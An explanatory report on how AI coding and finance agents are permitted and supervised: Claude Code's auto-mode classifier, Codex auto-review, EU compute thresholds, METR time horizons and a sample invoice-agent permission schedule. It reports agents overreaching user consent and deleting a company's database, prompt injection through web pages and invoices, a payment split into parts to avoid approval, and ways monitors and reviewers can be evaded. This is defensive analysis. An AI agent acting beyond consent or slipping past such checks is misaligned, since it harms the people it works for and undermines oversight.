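The classifier is a separate AI model that evaluates an action before it runs. In manual mode, a person does this instead by answering permission prompts, each covering one tool call. Most edits inside the project also trigger a prompt in this mode.

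Programmers usually keep a project under version control, which records each change, so they can find and reverse a bad edit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, files that hold the agent's own settings are an exception. The agent cannot edit them freely even when they are inside the project, presumably because it could then loosen its own limits.

American law forbids unlisted jobs for 15-year-olds and allows them for 17-year-olds, whereas Claude Code sends unlisted actions to a reviewer. Using a reviewer avoids many needless refusals but makes safety depend on how well the reviewer works.

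### What the classifier blocks

In March the classifier had more than twenty block rules, in four groups:

- destroying data for good, or sending internal data outside;
- weakening security, for example by switching off logs or changing the agent's own permissions;
- trusting things without good reason, such as running code from an unknown source or searching for passwords and access tokens;
- skipping review or affecting other people, as when the agent changes a live system or stops a job it did not start.

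The third group covers the kind of search that led to the PocketOS deletion.

Under narrow exceptions, the agent may install packages the project already lists, use a credential with the service it belongs to, and upload work to the branch (a separate line of development) it is working on. Anthropic has since widened the last exception to include uploads straight to a project's main branch, which the classifier blocked in March. The classifier still checks what these uploads contain.

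The rules also differ in how much a user's consent counts. Anthropic's configuration guide distinguishes "soft denies", which a user can override with a specific request, from "hard denies", which no request can override. The built-in hard deny covers sending code or secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

A hard deny works only if the classifier detects the action. In the March tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 simulated leaks, though Anthropic has since changed the model and the rules. For actions that must never happen, the guide recommends a fixed rule that blocks the command before it reaches the classifier.

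To clear a soft deny, the user has to name the action and what makes it dangerous. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. The approval normally covers one action. A user can also forbid something in conversation, and the classifier blocks it until the user lifts the ban. But the ban can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, so a fixed rule is safer here too.

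The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removed the file and page contents because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. Without this information, if the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked the job up or guessed.

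When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

These limits should rarely interrupt harmless work by chance. In the March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so twenty wrong blocks would take about 5,000 actions on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of any three given actions all being wrongly blocked would be about 1 in 16 million. In practice, the errors come in clusters, because a classifier without the information that a company owns a certain server will block every attempt to reach it. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually result from this kind of missing information.

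### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. In a plan, the agent describes what it intends to do before it edits anything. Anthropic infers that many people approve single commands by reflex, a habit known as approval fatigue.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. The automated reviewer in a rival product approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and fatigue can't explain that rate. Users who reject a plan haven't necessarily spotted a danger either, since many probably just wanted a different design.

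A controlled study gives much better evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier. The full breakdown follows from the totals it published:

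| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the human reviewer and the classifier, they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. At this level of attention, a human check adds almost nothing to the automated one.

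The testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The most likely reason is tiredness or habit. Another possibility is that testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

The study probably exaggerates how careless people are at work. The testers used an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything of their own. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what, and may have assumed that finishing the coding task mattered most. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether people become more careful after catching one. Anthropic also sells the product and was about to make the classifier its default. Still, developers would have to be several times as attentive as the testers to match 89%.

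Independent research also finds that people approve too much, though by a smaller margin. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or adding $12 of travel insurance, went beyond the user's request.

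| Who decided | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The participant, on every action | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules, set in advance | 39.6% |

People may have done better here than in Anthropic's study because they saw few prompts, all in plain language. In the second row, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions every time, but participants still approved 46% of them. Claude Code's auto mode avoids some of this problem by blocking the action first and having the agent look for another way.

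Participants in the third group could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Yan added participants to this group after the first round of random assignment, so the comparison is a little less secure than in a fully randomised experiment.

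Software practitioners describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then ran a survey. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The true figures may well be worse, since people rarely exaggerate how careless they are.

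But attention also depends on what the agent asks for. In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A system that asks only about serious actions might therefore get better answers than one that asks about everything. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

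Reading an approval prompt carefully does not help if the prompt omits the action's effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, some of which may overlap with the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

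Some users stop approving each action and watch the agent instead. Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). A user who is watching can interrupt an agent that is taking the wrong approach, but may be too late to stop a deletion that takes seconds.

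### Consent that does not cover the action

Like any threshold, the classifier wrongly refuses some actions and wrongly permits others. In the March tests, Anthropic ran it on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. It refused 0.4% of the ordinary actions and permitted 17% of the overreaching ones, or about nine.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only overreach that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. If subtler cases went unnoticed, the classifier might do worse on them.

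Anthropic chose this balance between the two errors. A quick first check blocks anything that looks doubtful, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one blocked. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of which overreach:

| Invented case, with Anthropic's error rates | Harmless actions refused | Overreaching actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | About 850 | 0.7 |
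| Both checks | About 40 | 1.7 |

The second check prevents about 810 needless refusals but lets through one more overreaching action. Even with both checks, about 40 of the 48 blocks would be mistakes. That is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a wrong refusal. If the extra overreaching action deleted a company's only copy of its data, the quick check alone would have been the better choice.

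In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) as consent to a force-push. In others, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Much like a parent who agrees to farm work without knowing about the pesticide, these users had consented to something, but not to the danger. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

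This probably explains part of why the classifier caught 83% of real overreach in March but 89% of planted commands in the tester study. A dangerous command planted in an unrelated session is unlikely to follow a vague request that looks like consent.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a stricter definition of consent, which requires the user to authorise an action before or as it happens. Even an enthusiastic question does not count, and neither does silence, an earlier approval for different work, or the agent's belief that the user obviously wanted the change.

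This definition would be tiresome if it applied to every action. Someone who asks "can we fix this?" about a spelling mistake nearly always wants it fixed, and can undo the edit if not. The same question about a live database should not count as permission to change it. The harder an action is to reverse, the more specific the consent should be. Claude Code roughly follows this principle: it allows most edits but requires a precise request for a force-push.

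### Why the default changed

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another mode. It has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic argued that the classifier should be compared with what users actually do. A quarter of interactive sessions were starting with permission prompts switched off.

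For those users, a classifier that misses 17% of overreaching actions is a large improvement. Anthropic concedes in its March paper that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully. Such readers can easily return to manual mode, so the change makes sense if they are rare, as the tester study suggests.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason, since an agent that does not stop for approval can work for hours on a large task. The company reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more sets of code changes, though those customers may have been more productive to begin with.

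Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is less convincing than the tester study. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode, and they may choose manual approval for the most dangerous work.

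Some of Anthropic's customers review riskier actions themselves instead of leaving them to auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call when working on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted. A manager at the health company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages, because they can't be reliably taken back. If many users divide their work this way, manual sessions would have more serious accidents even if human review and auto mode worked equally well.

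### How OpenAI's Codex compares

Codex, the coding agent of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, offers a similar choice of reviewer:

| Who reviews risky actions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Manual mode | Default mode |
| A model | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| Nobody | Bypass permissions | Full Access |

Codex and Claude Code differ mainly in what triggers review. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can change files only in certain folders and has no network access, and it needs approval to go beyond those limits. Claude Code can also run commands in a sandbox, but its auto mode sorts them mainly by what they do.

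*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In manual mode, a person would have received all 720 requests.

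OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it doesn't expand the sandbox. OpenAI gives the same reasons as Anthropic for offering it: people who tire of prompts approve commands they don't understand, write overly broad exceptions or switch to Full Access. But OpenAI has been more cautious about making it the default, and its documentation still lists the user as the standard reviewer.

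Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreaching actions in OpenAI's tests, and Claude Code's reviewer caught 83% in Anthropic's. OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's 52 were real, so comparing the two rates does not show which reviewer is better.

A direct comparison that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, is not decisive either. It measured how often hidden instructions in web pages and other content hijacked an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the difference seems to come from the models and not from the reviewers. OpenAI also updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

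A sandbox limits the damage whether or not anyone judges the action correctly, but the reviewer never sees what happens inside. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm there, or could make an innocent-looking request to leave. They also found cases where testers misled the reviewer into approving commands.

OpenAI adds fixed rules for some of the riskiest actions. On its own computers, OpenAI lets Codex reach expected network addresses, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a call to an outside tool always needs approval if the tool's label marks it as destructive. This rule works only if the supplier labels the tool honestly.

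## Training compute, test scores and verified users as thresholds

Claude Code and Codex assess one action at a time. Judging a whole model by a single number would be simpler, just as checking a date of birth is simpler than watching a teenager work. The closest thing to age in AI law is training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The European Union uses it to identify the models that need the most oversight.

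### Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The threshold was unchanged in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

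Developers can estimate the total with a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Another trillion tokens would push the total above it. The Act counts cumulative computation, so later rounds of training add to the total.

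The Commission's guidelines also cover models made from other models. If a developer distils a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it, the smaller model's compute total includes the original's, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (Slaughter and May) explains that a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

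A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities, according to the law firm Freshfields. A model below the threshold still qualifies if technical evaluations show such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. American child labour law is stricter in this respect, since a 17-year-old cannot get permission to use a meat slicer by demonstrating skill with it.

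Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. They must then also assess and reduce the model's risks. The threshold does not decide which actions an agent may take, because a model's training compute is the same whether an agent uses it to read a log or to delete a database. The threshold is more like the $500,000 in annual sales that brings an American business under the Fair Labor Standards Act than the minimum age for driving a forklift.

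### Does compute still track ability?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. Two people with the same records should also reach about the same total, whereas they could argue at length about how dangerous a model is. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives the ease of identifying models in advance as the main reason lawmakers use compute despite its faults.

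Compute is easier to measure accurately than a mill child's age, which was judged from height or teeth. But it is only a rough proxy for ability, which is itself only a rough proxy for danger. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and called fixed thresholds shortsighted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes this criticism and describes several ways the relationship can break down.

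One problem with a fixed compute threshold is that training methods become more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. In three years, a model as capable as one trained at the threshold today would need only an eighth as much compute, about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, and the presumption would not apply to it.

Distillation can likewise produce a capable model with little compute. The guidelines therefore count the original model's compute, but that works only if the regulator knows which model was the original. A developer who trains a small model on answers from a rival's model may not know how much compute the rival used, and has little reason to ask. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so it falls far below the one-third threshold even if it gives the model a dangerous new skill.

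Developers can also use more computing power when the model answers a question, for example by letting it reason for longer or try many answers and keep the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. An older model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its usual computing power, but two customers could still get quite different abilities from the same model. A threshold that accounted for this would have to depend on how each customer used the model, which would be much harder for a regulator to check.

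A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10²⁶. Covering so many models could overwhelm regulators and burden developers whose models are unremarkable by then.

These criticisms call for opposite changes, since better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold and the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but any new figure will make one of the two problems worse. The work from 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of arguments and forecasts. It explains how the link between compute and ability could weaken, but does less to measure how much it has weakened. Compute may therefore still be a reasonable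 first filter, especially since the Commission can look at individual models on both sides of the threshold.

### Time horizons

Test scores measure ability more directly than training compute does. One of the best known is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It does not measure how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually complete tasks several times faster than people do when they succeed.

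METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's time horizon. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, at which time Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on November 20, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information cited in *AI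 Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

A 50% success rate is useful for comparing models but far too low for most permissions. On METR's type of curve, the chance of success falls with the length of the task:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The table assumes *h* is 40 hours and uses an invented value of 1 for *b*.

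| Success rate required | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 10 hours |
| 99% | 24 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.4 minutes |

A company that can tolerate one failure in a hundred would therefore have to limit this agent to tasks shorter than half an hour. But that figure comes from the end of the curve, where a few faulty test tasks could change it a lot. METR reports 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, because measuring those accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

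The horizons are also uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that the doubling time is robust but individual horizons are not. If the people who timed the tasks were faster or slower than average by about as much as people typically differ, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. A model measured at 40 hours might then have a true horizon of about 17 hours, below a permission threshold of 20.

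Equal increases in the time horizon do not represent equal gains in ability, either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

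More fundamentally, a task's length is a poor guide to its danger. Typing a command to delete a database takes a person a few seconds, so a licence based on task length would permit it before almost anything else. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database ran on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour time horizon was one of the longest METR had then measured, so a company that granted permissions by time horizon would have let the agent do nearly everything.

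### Uneven skill across tasks

A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

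An agent's average test score doesn't show whether it can do a particular task. An agent that passes half its tests may always fail at one kind of job, and a company that assigns it that job every morning will get a failure every morning. Tracking how often the agent's live work needs correction, separately for each skill, would reveal this within days.

The differences remain large in newer systems. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures from inside OpenAI:

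| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Checks on training runs | 79% |
| Research tasks of two to four hours | 46% |
| Complex coding for running models | 25% |

The simple average is 50%, which would be a poor guide to either the first kind of work or the last. Even the ranking of two models can depend on the subject. On an index compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

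Tests also favour work that a program can mark automatically. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on them. In one, the models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a good test is a different skill from recognising a dangerous command, but the result is a reason not to infer judgment from coding scores.

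A similar gap appears in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from test scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because the test scores are extrapolated and the companies' figures depend on the mix of jobs that staff give to agents. But even a threefold gap would matter to a business that set permissions by test score.

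### One model with two levels of access

Some permissions depend on the user instead of the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model, released under two names on November 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations can apply to use it through two verification programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

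Fable blocks penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses), writing code that exploits those weaknesses, and most biology research. According to Pogorelec (2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*), two older models answer these requests instead: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

There is good reason to consider the user here, because the ability to find software vulnerabilities is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. A request to find a way into a hospital's network may look the same whether it comes from the hospital's security team or from an extortionist. American farm law makes a similar distinction when it lets a 12-year-old drive a parent's tractor but not a neighbour's.

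Blocking everyone else leads to refusals of harmless requests. When the first version of Fable came out in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the model's cautious safeguards would sometimes catch such requests. The safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce these mistakes, but kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology.

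In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than version 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two subjects accounted for all the blocks, about three-quarters of version 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The fall in blocks cannot confirm this, because a filter that missed dangerous requests more often would also block fewer requests.

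### What verifying a user leaves open

Anthropic invites applications from organisations "pursuing beneficial applications in cybersecurity or biomedical research", so its approval depends on who the applicant is and what the applicant intends to do. A careful check could establish that a security company exists, employs the people it names and does the work it describes.

Approving an organisation does not establish who is using the model at any given time. An intruder with a stolen password would appear to be the approved company, just as children with borrowed papers passed PSSI's checks. An employee with a grudge would already have access. The organisation's purpose can also change, so Anthropic would need to keep monitoring how customers use the model after approving them.

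Verifying users also doesn't show how reliably the agent works. PocketOS was a legitimate customer with a legitimate task when it lost its database. An honest user's agent may also follow instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. Either failure could do more harm with Mythos than with Fable, because the safeguards that might stop a dangerous step are weaker in Mythos.

Anthropic also gives Claude Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity program more limited access to Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. Because the product restricts the task, less depends on the customer's honesty, much as a teenager's carelessness is less dangerous when an adult keeps the key to the baler.

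## A trial permission schedule for an AI agent, and where the comparison with minors fails

A business could have a teenager in the office or an AI agent pay its invoices. The task is easy to describe, the main danger is obvious, and every mistake has a dollar value, so it is a convenient job for trying out the rules from labour law and machine licensing.

### Singapore's official guidance

A company writing rules for such an agent can start from government guidance. Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, Josephine Teo, launched a framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 22, 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents.

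The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, assesses an agent's risk by how likely a mistake is and how much harm it could do. An agent is riskier if it can change data as well as read it, if its actions are hard to reverse, or if it takes in material from outside the company. An invoice agent is risky on all three counts because it spends money, payments are hard to recall, and strangers can send it documents.

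The framework recommends giving each agent only the tools and data its task needs, and introducing it gradually. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department. Employees should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a clerk who may sign for $2,000 could not authorise an agent to pay $3,000.

IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, but it also describes agents that need approval only above a set amount, and it lets each company choose that amount. Checking every payment may not be safer, because a person who has to approve forty a day will probably stop reading them.

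The agency updated the framework on May 20. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new version separates the responsibilities of platform providers from those of companies that build applications on the platforms, and adds case studies from businesses and government agencies.

### A schedule for an agent that pays invoices

The schedule below is an illustration with invented figures. The company buys from 400 suppliers and receives 40 invoices each working day. Thirty of these average $250, and the other ten average $3,000.

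| Part of the scheme | Rule for a new agent |
|---|---|
| Who qualifies | One tested combination of model, instructions and tools, with its own login |
| Which tasks | Permitted: reading invoices, matching them to orders and delivery records, paying suppliers on the approved list. Banned: adding suppliers, changing bank details, editing its own permissions, creating other agents, any payment over $25,000, and anything on neither list |
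| Under what limits | Without approval, $1,000 per supplier in any 30 days and $10,000 a day. With approval, $50,000 a day in total |
| With whose consent | An approver outside the purchasing department, for any payment above the unapproved limits or more than twice the supplier's usual invoice |
| Under whose supervision | A clerk, who checks and releases each of the first 300 small payments |
| Who checks and punishes | The finance director answers for losses, and an internal auditor can suspend the agent |

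As in the American rules for 14- and 15-year-olds, any job not on the task list is forbidden, including one that nobody thought to list. The schedule limits money instead of hours because an agent does not get tired but can empty a bank account.

The agent is never allowed to change bank details, however good its record is. A fraudster can send a genuine-looking invoice that asks the company to use a new account. The company can usually ask for a credit if the agent overpays a real supplier, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster.

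The supervised stage takes ten working days. If all 300 payments are correct, the agent's error rate is probably below about 1%, at 95% confidence. At 1%, the agent would make about six wrong payments among the 630 small ones in a month, costing roughly $1,600 if nobody recovered the money. The company has to decide whether the clerk's time is worth more than that loss. A very good agent, which makes one mistake in 1,000 payments, has about a 74% chance of passing the stage at the first attempt.

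The agent's record is weak evidence about its worst day, when an attacker takes control of it or the model receives a kind of invoice it cannot handle. The limits matter more than the record on such a day because they cap the loss at $10,000 if the approver is alert and $50,000 if the approver accepts everything.

A general risk score could not have produced these figures. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how far its effects could spread and whether anyone can undo them. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers. The invoice agent would probably get a 3 for its authority to carry out transactions, whether its limit was $500 or $500,000. The framework also averages the twelve scores to separate low risk from medium, but a single 2 already rules out the low tier, so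 the average never changes the result. A company can use such a rating to identify an agent that needs close attention, but not to decide how much the agent should be allowed to spend.

### A $4,000 payment in eight parts

Suppose a false invoice for $4,000 arrives from a supplier on the approved list. The agent should send it to the approver. Instead, perhaps because of an instruction hidden in the invoice, it makes eight payments of $500, or eight agents make one each. Whether these payments avoid approval depends on whether the company counts them separately or adds them together, including across agents.

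| How the company applies the $1,000 limit | Paid without approval by one agent | Paid without approval by eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| To each payment | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| To each agent's payments to a supplier | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| To all agents' payments to a supplier | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The schedule uses the bottom row, similar to how Britain's 1833 Act counted a child's total hours across all mills. The company's payment system should enforce the limit because it can add up what each supplier has received from all agents.

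The rule has gaps. If one fraudster controls eight suppliers on the approved list, each can receive $500 without triggering any limit. The ban on adding suppliers helps only if the employees who approved those eight checked them properly. A patient fraudster could also take $1,000 every 30 days. The rule can also be too strict. A courier firm that sends eight genuine $500 invoices a month will generate six needless requests for approval until somebody checks its history and raises its limit.

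The ban on creating other agents removes another way around the limits. IMDA warns that current identity systems usually assume one unique individual and struggle with agents that create further agents. The common law has long restricted a similar practice among people. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that someone acting for another person may normally appoint a sub-agent only with that person's apparent consent, or in an emergency when the two cannot communicate. An unpaid invoice is rarely an emergency, so the ban does little to hinder the company.

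### A model replaced overnight

If the firm that supplies the agent replaces its model after 300 payments without an error, the agent keeps its name, login and record, even though the previous model made those payments.

The schedule grants permission to a tested combination of model, instructions and tools, so the agent goes back to supervised practice if any of these changes. Sivak and Schoettle's proposal to retest a driverless car after an update is a close precedent. Liu and colleagues also call for a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change.

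Repeating the full practice period after every update would be expensive, because with monthly updates the agent would spend ten of about 21 working days under supervision. The company could instead run the new model on several hundred old invoices, for which the company already knows the right answers, and then supervise only two days of live payments. The old invoices would quickly show whether the model had become worse at ordinary work, but not how it handles a new kind of fraud.

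None of this helps if the supplier changes the model without telling the company. The company needs a contract that requires notice of changes and, ideally, lets it keep the old version until testing is complete. IMDA advises companies to agree on such obligations with outside suppliers, and Baker McKenzie reports that the May update recommends formal control of changes to prevent small modifications from causing larger problems elsewhere.

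The agent's surroundings can also change while its model stays the same. IMDA gives the example of one agent inventing a stock figure that leads others to order too much or too little. If a warehouse agent wrongly records a delivery, the invoice agent may find that the invoice matches the record perfectly and pay for goods that never arrived.

### An approver who accepts nearly everything

The approver receives about 210 requests a month. Accepting 208 of them would be right if two of the invoices were wrong, but alarming if twenty were.

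According to Baker McKenzie, the updated Singapore framework suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. Response times are useful because nobody can check an invoice against an order in two seconds. But an approver can also wait a minute and then approve without checking, so the auditor needs to test approvers by planting false invoices, as designers of promotion systems for agents have proposed.

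Suppose the auditor plants ten a month and sends the approver for retraining after three or more misses:

| Share of false invoices the approver usually catches | Chance of retraining in a given month |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 14%, about the rate in Anthropic's study of testers | Almost 100% |

The test separates careful approvers from careless ones fairly well. A careful approver will still fail it about once every 14 months, so a failure should lead to training, not dismissal. The test also assumes that planted invoices are about as hard to spot as real fraud.

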